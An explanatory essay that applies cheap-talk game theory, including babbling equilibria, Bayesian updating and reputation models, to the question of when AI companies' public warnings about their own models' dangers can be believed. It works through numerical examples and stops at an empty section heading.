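# Babbling equilibria and the cost of ignoring AI developers' danger warnings

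## Warnings from a party with a stake: the basic terms

Companies that build artificial intelligence sometimes say that one of their own systems is dangerous. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic described a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it had decided against general release because of the model's large gain in capabilities. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, compared this to telling people that a bomb is about to fall on them and then selling them the shelter, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

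Anthropic may have been right about the model and Altman about the marketing, but people outside the company had little way to tell. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, calls the worst outcome of such a situation a babbling equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the speaker's messages have no connection with the truth, listeners ignore them, and neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. If governments and the public reach this point with AI developers, they will ignore true warnings along with empty ones.

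### Sender, receiver and cheap talk

The basic model has two players. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, calls the informed player the sender and the uninformed player the receiver. The sender learns a fact and sends a message. The receiver sees the message but not the fact, and chooses an action. Both then get a payoff, which may depend on the fact, the message and the action.

The sender is the developer, and the receiver is whoever hears the developer and has to make a decision, such as a regulator, a government or the public. The message is a danger warning, meaning a developer's public statement that one of its own systems has, or may have, a seriously harmful capability. This definition excludes general forecasts about where AI is heading and alarms from staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports such alarms, drawing on more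 than two dozen sources, but an employee who talks to a reporter has different things to gain and lose than the company does, and is better treated as a separate sender.

Developers know things their audiences don't. Axios' *The AI twilight zone*, from September 2026, points out that the big laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months ahead. A warning may therefore concern something nobody outside the laboratories can examine yet.

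A message is cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, it binds nobody and the receiver cannot check it. Sobel compares three everyday signals. A doctor's framed degree is fairly trustworthy because doctors face large penalties for faking one. A celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic costs the manufacturer money, and perhaps damages the celebrity's reputation if the product is bad. A telephone message costs next to nothing, and the caller can say anything. A press statement that a model is dangerous resembles the telephone message. Keeping the model off the market is different because the company gives up sales, although Altman complained that scarcity might help sell it. A costly signal is an act or statement that a sender with a false claim would lose too much by copying, and whether a particular act of withholding qualifies is open to argument.

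Cheap talk can still matter a great deal because, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) observe in *Cheap Talk*, it has no direct effect on payoffs but people respond to it, and their responses affect payoffs. In their example, a firm called Rayco wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs but does not know whether her ability is high or low. Rayco wants her in the demanding job if her ability is high and in the undemanding one if it is low. Suppose Sally wants the same match, because she would be bored by a job that was too easy and overwhelmed by one that was too hard. Then she tells Rayco her true ability and Rayco believes her, because a lie would only put her in the wrong job.

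Now suppose the demanding job pays better and performance is hard to monitor, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would say "My ability is high" in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from hearing it, even when it is true.

### Equilibrium, babbling and belief

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour and beliefs in which neither side gains by changing its own behaviour alone. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) breaks this into three requirements. The sender picks the message that serves it best, given how the receiver will react. The receiver picks the action that serves it best, given its beliefs. The receiver's beliefs after each message fit how the sender uses that message.

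The receiver's prior is the probability it holds before it hears anything, and its posterior is the probability it holds afterwards. Rayco's prior that Sally is able is 50%. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Rayco earns 1 from an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 from a less able Sally in the undemanding job, and nothing from a mismatch. Based on its prior alone, Rayco would earn an average of 0.5 from offering the demanding job and 1.5 from offering the undemanding job, so it would offer the undemanding job.

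Babbling is possible even when Sally has no reason to lie. If Rayco has decided to ignore her, she may as well say anything at all, and if she does, Rayco is right to ignore her. Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium of this kind. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd when the two sides want the same thing, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. But if Sally always wants the better-paid job, her incentives alone are enough to make her words uninformative, so babbling is not absurd.

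A developer would be babbling, in the technical sense, if it attached the same grave, well-written warning to every model it released, safe or not, because the receiver could not use the warnings to tell one model from another. Babbling in this sense need not be nonsense. Every sentence might be sincere, and some of the warnings would be true.

A message is informative if it changes the receiver's belief, and influential if it also changes what the receiver does. A message can easily be informative without being influential. With the payoffs above, Rayco should offer Sally the demanding job only if it thinks she is more than 75% likely to be able. If a lukewarm reference raises its estimate from 50% to 60%, Rayco has learned something but makes the same offer as before. A danger warning can fail in the same way if an official takes it seriously and raises his estimate of the danger, but not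 enough to justify acting.

### What a developer gains and loses by being believed

The most obvious gain from warnings is attention. Landymore's *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (2026) reports on a commercial that Anthropic would have had little reason to pay for if alarm did not hold an audience. A larger gain is investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) argues that a technology able to wipe out civilization can surely handle office email, and that encouraging this thought suited Anthropic and OpenAI while both were considering enormous stock-market listings. Warnings can also lead to rules that burden rivals. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* says such talk reinforces the impression that only a few companies can build AI safely. If people come to believe this, those companies may get a licence that smaller competitors cannot.

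But warnings can also bring developers restrictions, delays and lost customers. After an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning, members of Congress from both parties called for guardrails or new regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on data centres. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and that Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Axios wrote in March that the message that works on investors is a scary pitch to consumers, and cited a poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. Warnings can put off investors too. Anthropic listed existential risks to humanity among the risk factors in its share offering prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

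A developer that profits from alarm has a reason to warn about harmless models, which makes its warnings less informative. Its silence is also less informative if it fears restrictions, because it then has a reason to keep quiet about a dangerous model. The two motives are unlikely to cancel out. Their balance probably changes with the developer's circumstances, such as whether it is raising money or facing a bill in Congress, and the receiver usually can't tell which motive was stronger at the time.

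A warning can be true even if the party giving it has a motive. Serazio himself says that talk of catastrophe can be both alarmist and advertising. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, Altman acknowledged in the bomb-shelter interview that some of the safety concerns are legitimate.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the commercial explanations outright. He points out that in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had no job in technology but was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more.

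This is good evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger to sell products. It is much less useful for judging a warning about a particular model. Someone who sincerely fears powerful AI in general may well warn at every release, and the receiver needs to know whether this sender would have stayed silent if this model were harmless.

### A running example

To illustrate the receiver's decision, suppose a developer is about to release a system, and the receiver's prior probability p that it is dangerous is 1%. If the danger is real and the receiver ignores it, the loss L is 1,000 in arbitrary units. Precaution costs c = 20 in the same units and averts the whole loss.

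Let q be the probability the receiver assigns to danger when it has to decide. It loses q × 1,000 on average if it ignores the danger, and 20 for certain if it takes precautions. Precaution is therefore worthwhile only when q is above the action threshold, c/L = 20/1,000 = 2%. A sensible receiver that has heard nothing takes no precautions, because its expected loss under the prior is 10, which is less than 20.

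We now add an honest but fallible source that warns about 90% of dangerous systems (its hit rate) and 20% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Out of 10,000 systems, the receiver should then expect the following.

| | Source warns | Source stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,070 | 7,930 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,070 systems that draw a warning, 90 are dangerous, which is about 4.3%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer without the table:

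posterior = (p × hit rate) / (p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

= (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.20) = 0.009 / 0.207 ≈ 4.3%

The warning raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 4.3%, past the 2% threshold, so it is influential as well as informative. The expected loss from ignoring it is about 43, more than twice the cost of precaution. Silence is also informative, because it lowers the probability to about 0.13%, but it doesn't change what the receiver does, since the receiver was not going to act anyway.

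The false-alarm rate of 20% is the share of harmless systems that draw a warning, not the share of warnings that are false. Because danger is rare, 1,980 of the 2,070 warnings, or 22 in every 23, concern harmless systems. The warnings are still worth acting on, since acting on 23 of them costs 460 and averts, on average, one loss of 1,000. Somebody who only counts the warnings that came to nothing may wrongly conclude that the source is worthless.

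Unlike in the example, real precautions seldom avert the whole loss, and a real receiver has to estimate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate from a short record. Most importantly, the source in the example has no stake. A developer that gains from alarm will warn about more harmless systems, which raises the false-alarm rate, while one that fears restrictions will report fewer real dangers, which lowers the hit rate. Both changes move the posterior back towards 1%. If the two rates become equal, a warning doesn't change the receiver's belief at all, which is what babbling means.

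### The evidence and what it can show

Several kinds of evidence help show how close real warnings have come to that point. Theory can establish which incentives allow informative talk and what a receiver loses by not listening. It cannot settle how people actually behave, and Farrell and Rabin concede that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. Laboratory experiments can measure that gap because the experimenter sets the payoffs and knows whether each message is true, but the subjects play for small sums. Studies of weather and terrorism warnings examine people whose safety was at risk, and can show whether repeated false alarms make them less likely to heed warnings. The results apply only partly to AI companies, which have much more to sell than a weather forecaster does.

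The only direct evidence is how people have responded to AI developers' own warnings since 2019, when OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. That record can show who believed the warnings and what they did in response. It is a poor guide to whether they were right to believe them, because when a developer withholds or restricts a model, nobody observes the harm that an open release would have done. Proposals to penalize false warnings, or to let outsiders check warnings, rest partly on theory and partly on experience with other industries. This evidence can show at most the conditions under which a remedy should work.

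## Theory: when warnings stop carrying information

The running example took the source's hit rate and false-alarm rate as given. But a developer with a stake chooses when to warn, so both rates depend on what it gains by being believed. A model with two possible states of the world shows which gains allow honest warnings.

### Two kinds of system, two possible responses

Suppose, as before, that a system has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and that the receiver takes precautions only if it thinks danger is more than 2% likely. The developer knows whether the system is dangerous. We say the developer is heeded if the receiver takes precautions. Let g_D be the developer's net gain from being heeded when the system is dangerous, and g_S its net gain from being heeded when the system is harmless. Either number can be negative.

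These gains depend on three quantities. Alarm brings the developer some benefit m, such as investment or rules that burden its rivals. Precautions cost it r in delays and lost sales. If the receiver ignores a real danger, the developer bears a part d of the harm through, for example, lawsuits or a ruined reputation. A heeded warning spares it that loss, so g_S = m − r and g_D = m − r + d. The numbers below are invented and use the units of the running example, where the whole harm is 1,000.

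| m | r | d | g_S | g_D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 30 | −4 | 26 | Honest warnings are possible |
| 10 | 6 | 30 | 4 | 34 | No warning changes what the receiver does |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | −4 | −1 | Real danger goes unreported |

When g_D is positive and g_S is negative, the developer and the receiver both want precautions if the system is dangerous and not otherwise. Honesty is then an equilibrium. Suppose the developer warns if and only if the system is dangerous. A receiver that hears a warning is certain of danger and takes precautions, while one that hears nothing is certain of safety and does not. With the numbers in the table, neither type of developer wants to deviate, because one with a dangerous system would lose 26 by keeping quiet and one with a harmless system would lose 4 by raising a false alarm.

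Babbling is an equilibrium for the same developer, as it was for Sally, because a developer that nobody listens to loses nothing by attaching the same warning to every system.

When both gains are positive, the developer wants precautions whatever the truth. If one message made precautions more likely than another, the developer would always send the more effective one. Every message it sends must therefore lead to the same action. That action is to do nothing, because the receiver's beliefs after different messages must average out to the prior of 1% and so cannot all lie above 2%. The messages may still be informative. One tone of voice might move the receiver's estimate to 1.5% and another to 0.5%, but the receiver would do nothing in either case.

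When both gains are negative, the developer avoids any message that makes precautions more likely, in both states. Again all the messages it sends lead to the same action, and real danger goes unreported. The trouble in this case is not disbelief. The receiver may be quite ready to act on the first warning it hears, and the developer keeps quiet because it knows that. (If the prior were 5% instead, the receiver would take precautions unless somebody reassured it. This developer would then reassure it about every system, and its reassurances would be worthless.)

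Two of the developers in the table have the same g_S of −4 and differ only in d, the harm they would bear themselves. The one that would bear 30 out of 1,000 has reason to speak up, but the one that would bear 3 does not. A developer that would bear nothing has equal g_D and g_S, so it will match its messages to the truth only if m and r balance exactly. *Robust equilibria in binary cheap-talk games* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) studies senders like this, whose preferences do not depend on the truth. It finds that only babbling equilibria, or equivalent ones, survive every small change in the sender's payoffs, although some informative equilibria survive some changes.

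g_S can also be positive while g_D is negative. This could happen if precautions begin with an inspection that clears a harmless system within days but leads to a long ban on a dangerous one. A developer might welcome the attention from a short inspection but dread the ban. Only developers with harmless systems would then want the receiver to heed their warnings, so the receiver would have no reason to.

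In *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025) prove that when the receiver has only two actions, messages can change the receiver's choice only if both sides prefer one action in at least one state and both prefer the other in at least one other state. This holds for any number of states. When this condition is met and the two sides agree in every state, an equilibrium in which messages affect the choice always exists. If they disagree in some states, whether one exists depends on the payoffs and on how likely each state is. The rule does not hold with three or more actions, where Kamada and Siththaranjan find examples of informative talk even between parties with completely opposed preferences. With only two states, however, a receiver whose preferences are completely opposed to the sender's does no better than under babbling.

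### Degrees of danger

Dangers vary in severity, and a receiver can often choose how much precaution to take. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the standard treatment of such cases, shows that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's will divide the range of possible facts into intervals and report only which interval the truth lies in.

In the usual worked example, the severity t of the danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses a level of precaution a and loses (a − t)², so it wants precaution to equal severity. The developer loses (a − t − b)², so it wants precaution to exceed severity by b. The bias b is a fixed positive number that the receiver knows.

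Exact honesty is impossible, however small the developer's bias b is. If the receiver took reported numbers at face value, a developer with a bias of 0.1 and a system of severity 0.5 would report 0.6. If the receiver anticipated this and subtracted 0.1, the developer would report 0.7. Developers can still report coarse categories honestly, because a developer that wants slightly more precaution than the facts justify will not claim the next category up if that would bring far more precaution than it wants.

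Suppose the developer says "low" when severity is below some cut x, and "high" when it is above. The receiver does best by choosing the midpoint of the interval, which is x/2 after "low" and (1 + x)/2 after "high". A developer whose system sits exactly at the cut must like these two levels equally, or developers with systems close to the cut would want to send the wrong message. Its ideal level, x + b, therefore has to lie halfway between them:

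x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = (1 − 4b)/2.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is at 0.3, and the receiver chooses precaution of 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A developer whose system has severity 0.2 wants precaution of 0.3. "High" would lead to 0.35 too much precaution and "low" to only 0.15 too little, so the developer truthfully reports "low".

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) calculate in *Noisy talk* that the receiver's expected squared error in this equilibrium is 37/1,200, or about 0.031. A receiver that learns nothing would choose 0.5 every time, with an expected squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. Hearing one of two possible messages from a source with a known bias thus removes 63% of the error.

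With more than two messages, the same condition has to hold at every cut. It makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has length w, then N intervals have a total length of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N distinguishable messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

An equilibrium with two messages requires b below 1/4, and one with three requires b below 1/12. When b is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling.

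| Bias b | Largest number of distinguishable messages | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | 0.083 |

Because the intervals get longer as severity rises, a developer inclined to overstate danger is more precise when it reassures than when it warns. At b = 0.1, "low" means the severity lies in an interval of length 0.3, while "high" means it lies in one of length 0.7. For a developer inclined to understate danger, the intervals get shorter as severity rises, so its warnings are more precise than its reassurances.

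The developer gains nothing on average from its bias. At b = 0.1 the receiver chooses 0.15 30% of the time and 0.65 the other 70%. The average is 0.5, which is what the receiver would choose if the developer said nothing. Blume and colleagues also show that in equilibrium the developer's expected loss, averaged over all the systems it might build, is always the receiver's plus b². Babbling therefore raises both losses by the same amount.

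The result still holds, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in its original proof and supplied a corrected proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

The limit of 1/4 depends on squared losses and on every severity being equally likely, so it can't serve as a benchmark for a real company. It also assumes a single one-way message that always arrives intact. Blume and colleagues show that if errors sometimes change the message, informative talk is possible for any bias below 1/2. A receiver that knows "low" may be an error responds to it with somewhat more precaution than if messages were reliable. A developer inclined to overstate danger prefers that extra precaution, so it is more willing to admit that a danger is small.

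*Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) finds that long exchanges between the two sides also improve the outcome for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35. So a regulator that questions a developer over several meetings might learn something even when a press release would carry no information. But the benefit may be limited in practice, because in the construction that Wolitzky describes, a random draw that neither side controls decides whether the developer gets to reveal more, and ordinary meetings have nothing like it.

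### Babbling as one equilibrium and as the only one

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver sticks to whatever action was best before anyone spoke. As Steg and colleagues point out, constructing it does not require knowing what the sender wants. In some games, babbling is the only possible outcome. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, note that this happens in Crawford and Sobel's setting if the sender always prefers a higher action, however high it already is. Babbling is also the only outcome in the worked version when the bias is 1/4 or more, and in the two-state model when the developer's gains are both positive or both negative.

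At a bias of 0.1, babbling and the two-message equilibrium both exist. Economists usually assume that people will settle on the more informative equilibrium because it is better for both sides on average. Chen and colleagues consider this argument weak, because the developer already knows its own system when it speaks, and developers with different systems prefer different equilibria. For example, a developer whose system has a severity of 0.4 wants a precaution of 0.5. It gets exactly that under babbling, but in the two-message equilibrium it would say "high" and get 0.65, so it prefers the equilibrium in which its warnings are ignored.

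The two situations can look identical from the outside, because in both the developer's warnings bear no relation to the truth and the audience ignores them. But the results are very different if the audience tries to stop ignoring the warnings.

Suppose the receiver in the running example decides to heed every warning about the next 10,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous. Ignoring every warning would cost it 1,000 for each dangerous system, or 100,000 in total. If the developer's gains are g_D = 26 and g_S = −4, the developer warns only about the 100 dangerous systems, and precautions cost 2,000. If both gains are positive, it warns about all 10,000 systems, and precautions cost 200,000, twice as much as ignoring every warning. If both gains are negative, it sends no warnings, and the receiver still loses 100,000.

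So where an honest equilibrium exists, each side behaves badly because it expects the other to, and a remedy can change those expectations without changing the developer's interests. An agreed vocabulary might do this, as might a regulator's public promise to respond to particular wording. Theorists have also proposed equilibrium refinements that rule out babbling in such games, and small costs can have the same effect. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) adds a slight cost of misreporting to Crawford and Sobel's model and finds, using one such refinement, that babbling does not survive unless it was already the only equilibrium.

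Where babbling is the only equilibrium, clearer language and a more open-minded audience do not help. A remedy has to change the developer's gains or the kind of message it sends. A penalty for false alarms, for example, could change the gains by turning g_S negative. The message could be one that the receiver can check, or one that makes the developer compare several dangers instead of rating one. A developer that keeps quiet because both its gains are negative has to gain more from reporting a real danger or lose more from hiding one, which a penalty for false alarms would not achieve.

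Choosing a remedy requires knowing what the developer would do if people believed its warnings. A record of ignored warnings can't establish this. Evidence about the developer's finances, legal exposure and plans is more useful, even though it doesn't show whether any particular warning is true.

### More than one speaker and more than one audience

The models treat the developer as a single person with fixed motives. In practice, a warning passes through researchers, lawyers, salespeople and executives, who want different things from it. The two-state model can represent some of this. Suppose the company always warns about a dangerous system, but its publicity-minded staff also have it warn about some harmless ones. The receiver knows that any error is a false alarm, but it can't tell which warnings are false.

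Out of 10,000 systems, 100 are dangerous. If the company warns about all of these and about 4,900 of the 9,900 harmless ones, 100 of its 5,000 warnings are true, which is the 2% at which precaution becomes worthwhile. The receiver should act on every warning if there are fewer false alarms than that, and on none if there are more, in which case the company's sincere researchers lose their influence along with the publicity-seekers. The company can therefore issue self-interested warnings about nearly half of its harmless systems and still be worth heeding. This is a special case of a result Kamada and Siththaranjan prove for two sides that agree in some states and disagree in others.

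By contrast, if internal caution leads the company's lawyers to block half of all warnings, true and false alike, the share of published warnings that are true does not change. The receiver should trust those warnings as much as before, but it will never hear about 50 of the 100 dangers.

Employees can also speak separately from their company, which gives the receiver two senders who know the same fact. Wolitzky describes equilibria in which both senders tell the whole truth because the receiver answers any disagreement between them with an action that both dislike. But he says that these equilibria do not seem very robust, and that it is realistic to expect only partial information even with several senders. The argument fits a company and its employees better than it fits two rival companies, since neither rival can usually see inside the other's unreleased model.

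A developer's warnings also have more than one audience. In the two-state model, the benefit m comes largely from investors and the cost r largely from regulators. A public warning reaches both at once, which can make it either more or less credible.

A developer with m = 4, r = 6 and d = 3 that speaks only to investors gains 4 by alarming them whether or not the danger is real, so they should ignore its warnings. If it speaks only to regulators, g_S = −6 and g_D = −3, so it never reports a danger. If it speaks to both in public, the investors' money partly makes up for the restrictions, so g_S = −2 and g_D = 1. An honest equilibrium then exists, even though neither private conversation could carry any information.

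Gigler's 1994 model, which Kevin Smith sets out in a Stanford lecture on cheap talk, works the same way. A company that reports strong demand for its product pleases the stock market but encourages its competitor to produce more. The company cannot tell either of them anything useful in private, but it can give both a rough idea of demand in public, provided it needs to raise neither too little money nor too much.

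The opposite can also happen. For the developer in the table with m = 10, r = 6 and d = 30, both gains are positive when it warns publicly, so its public warnings should change nobody's behaviour. If it reported to the regulator in confidence, the 10 from investors would drop out, leaving g_S = −6 and g_D = 24, and the regulator could believe it. But if the developer expects news of the report to reach investors, the 10 counts again, g_S is positive, and the regulator can no longer rely on the report.

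## Theory: why ignored warnings stay ignored

Suppose a developer has gains of g_D = 26 and g_S = −4. Honest warnings are possible with these gains, but the developer and the receiver are in a babbling equilibrium, in which the developer flips a coin to decide whether to warn and the receiver never takes precautions.

If only the developer changes, and starts to warn about dangerous systems and no others, the receiver still does nothing and the developer gains nothing. The developer may even lose money, because it has to pay for the testing that honest warnings require. If only the receiver changes, and starts to heed warnings, it does worse than before. Out of 10,000 systems, it hears warnings about 5,000, of which only 50 are dangerous, so it spends 100,000 on precautions that prevent 50,000 in harm. Both sides would gain by changing together, but neither has a reason to change first.

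If the developer announced that its warnings would be honest from now on, that announcement would also be cheap talk. A developer that wants precautions whether or not the danger is real would announce the same thing.

Babbling also prevents the audience from learning about the source. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, points out that if an adviser's messages depend on neither the facts nor the adviser's motives, the listener learns nothing about either. An audience that suspects a developer of opportunism will therefore be just as suspicious after a hundred such warnings.

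This argument assumes the receiver knows how the developer behaves. Real audiences are usually unsure what kind of source they have, and they revise their opinion of it as its warnings turn out true or false. An honest source can therefore gain trust through its record, but it can also lose trust very quickly.

### How one false alarm can end belief

Suppose the audience in the running example thinks there is a 70% chance that the source is honest, with the same 90% hit rate and 20% false-alarm rate as before. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the source is an opportunist who warns about every system. The 70% is the audience's trust in the source.

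A dangerous system then draws a warning with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 93%, and a harmless one with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 44%. With a prior of 1%, a warning implies

(0.01 × 0.93) / (0.01 × 0.93 + 0.99 × 0.44) ≈ 2.1%,

which is just above the action threshold of 2%. The audience takes precautions.

Now suppose the system turns out to be harmless. An honest source would have warned about it 20% of the time and an opportunist every time, so trust falls to

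(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 32%.

At that level of trust, the next warning implies only a 1.3% chance of danger, so the audience ignores it. The same calculation gives the effect of other events.

| What the audience observes | Trust afterwards | Probability of danger after the next warning |
|---|---|---|
| A warning about a system that proves harmless | 32% | 1.3% |
| A warning about a system that proves dangerous | 68% | 2.0% |
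| A warning whose truth never comes out | 33% | 1.3% |
| A public statement that "we found no danger" | 100% | 4.3% |

A true alarm slightly lowers trust in the source, from 70% to 68%, because an opportunist would certainly have warned about that system, while an honest source might have missed it. The audience needs trust of about 67% to act on a warning, so after two true alarms in a row it would ignore a third. A statement that a system is safe restores trust completely, even from 32%, because an opportunist never makes one.

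An honest source can do little to avoid the damage from false alarms. Its first warning will very probably be false, since 22 in every 23 of its warnings concern harmless systems. Its next warning would be heeded after one false alarm only if trust in the source started at 91% or higher, and after two only if it started at 98% or higher.

These results depend heavily on which kind of bad source the audience fears. If the audience fears an incompetent source, which warns about a random 21% of systems, a true alarm raises trust from 70% to 91%, and a false alarm lowers it only to 69%. If the audience fears a source that hides every danger, a single warning proves the source honest, while a reassurance about a system that turns out to be harmless lowers trust to 65%.

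So a developer's best way to regain trust depends on what its critics suspect. If they think it uses fear as marketing, as Altman said of Anthropic, it gains more trust by announcing that a model is harmless than by being right about a dangerous one. If they think its warnings are guesswork, it needs some of them to come true publicly. Critics who hold both views may interpret the same event in opposite ways.

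The example also starts very close to the action threshold, which is why one mistake matters so much. It assumes that people apply Bayes' rule exactly, which real audiences may not do.

### Opportunists who build up credit

An opportunist can do better than always warning if saying "we found no danger" restores trust completely. It can say this about a few unimportant systems and save its false alarms for when they would benefit it most. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, and they sometimes gain by exploiting the reputation they have built. For example, a developer that expects alarm to be worth 50 when it lists its shares has good reason to report honestly on ten earlier releases if a false alarm would gain it only 4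 each time.

Morris explains that the untrustworthy adviser in Sobel's model wants the opposite of what the listener wants, while a good adviser always tells the truth. If the good adviser also knows the truth exactly, one lie exposes a bad adviser, but audiences seldom have such a clear test. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend the model to people with imperfect inside information about financial assets. A misleading announcement may then have been an honest mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Similarly, a false alarm in the running example leaves the source with 32% trust rather than zero, because honest sources raise false alarms too.

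Reassurance builds less trust when an opportunist can imitate it. Suppose the audience knows that an opportunist would reassure it about 40% of systems, whatever the truth. If trust has fallen to 32%, one reassurance about a system that proves harmless now raises trust only to 48%, and a second raises it to 65%. The audience needs 55% trust to heed a warning in this case, less than before, because the opportunist raises fewer false alarms. An honest source can still regain enough trust, but it takes longer.

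An opportunistic adviser with a very low reputation has little reason to tell the truth. In one of Morris's examples, a biased adviser who cares much more about the future than the present tells the truth most often when its reputation is middling. When its reputation is very high or very low, the adviser lies most of the time, because one more message hardly changes that reputation. A developer whose warnings people already ignore has little influence left to lose from another false alarm, and its investors may still reward it for one.

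### Honest sources that hold back

Honest sources may also respond to these incentives, and Morris mainly studies this case. In his model, an adviser gives advice twice. Each time, the truth is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the adviser receives an imperfect signal that is right more than half the time. The listener hears the advice and chooses how strongly to act, and then everyone learns the truth. A good adviser wants what the listener wants. A bad adviser always wants a stronger response, so it prefers the listener to believe 1, which makes it an alarmist if 1 means danger.

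In the last round, the adviser has no reputation to protect, so unless the round is babbling, a good adviser tells the truth and a bad one always says 1. The listener therefore responds more strongly to 1 the more it trusts the adviser, so both kinds of adviser want to enter that round with a good reputation. In the first round, saying 0 improves an adviser's reputation and saying 1 damages it, even if 1 turns out to be correct. Morris proves that this holds in every equilibrium where first-round advice carries any information.

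A good adviser who sees signs of danger then faces a dilemma. In the running example, suppose the honest source has detected a possible danger in the current system, and the next system has stakes ten times as large. The source estimates the current risk at 4.3%, so a warning that people heed saves them 43 − 20 = 23 on average. Being heeded about the next system would save them about 49 on average, but a warning now has a 96% chance of being false, and people would then stop heeding the source. The expected loss from warning now is therefore about 46, twice what the warning would save, so a source that cares only about public safety would keep quiet.

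The audience can work this out too. If honest sources keep quiet about early dangers, every early warning comes from an opportunist, and the audience has no reason to believe it. Silence also stops being reassuring, because an honest source would have kept quiet even if it saw danger. Morris proves that if the second round matters enough relative to the first, no information gets through in the first. In his model, the audience can't tell honest advisers from alarmists because the honest ones want so much to look different.

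Babbling is certain only when the current decision matters much less than later ones. If the current decision matters more, there is an equilibrium in which the good adviser tells the truth. Honesty can also survive if the adviser knows the truth exactly or can later prove what its evidence was, and it is more likely to survive if the adviser dislikes lying for its own sake. Concern for reputation can also make a bad adviser more careful, and it helps the listener learn which kind of adviser it has. Morris finds that this concern can leave the listener better or worse off overall.

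A developer that warns about a modest danger today and expects to build much more dangerous systems later is in roughly the position he describes. Developers do publish warnings, so the effect is not complete, but outsiders cannot count the warnings a company decides not to give.

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that the damage can be total when a relationship has no fixed end. *Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains the model with a car mechanic who serves a long line of motorists, each of whom visits once. Half the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, and a bad one always replaces the engine. Each motorist knows what repairs the mechanic did on earlier cars but not what those cars needed, and can decline to hire him.

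Suppose a right repair is worth 1 to both the motorist and a good mechanic, and a wrong one is worth −2 to each. The mechanic weights today's payoff at 20% and future payoffs at 80%, and one more engine replacement would drive customers away for good. If the next car needs a new engine, replacing it brings him 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and no later business. A useless tune-up brings him 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, because it proves that he is good and keeps customers coming.

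The motorist foresees the useless tune-up and drives away. This puts the mechanic's reputation at stake one visit earlier, so he has the same reason to do the wrong repair then, and that visit's motorist also drives away. The same reasoning applies to every earlier visit, back to the first. The more weight a good mechanic gives to the future, the closer his average payoff comes to zero, however small the chance that he is bad.

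Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify two conditions behind this result: customers can stay away, and any behaviour that makes them want to take part may be read as a sign of a bad type. Danger warnings come close to meeting both conditions. People can stop listening, and they have reason to listen only to a source that sometimes warns, but every warning makes the source look a little opportunistic.

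A developer has one advantage over a mechanic without customers, who does no repairs and so cannot prove himself. The developer can keep issuing warnings and reassurances that people could later check against events.

Ely and Välimäki also find that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. A regulator that deals with the same few companies for years may therefore do better than a public whose attention comes and goes. But *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) describes a market that can break down completely even with a long-lived customer. In that market, the adviser who worries about reputation lacks expertise. Even a permanent regulator may therefore not prevent the losses if it doubts that a developer can recognise danger at all.

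### Reputations that companies share

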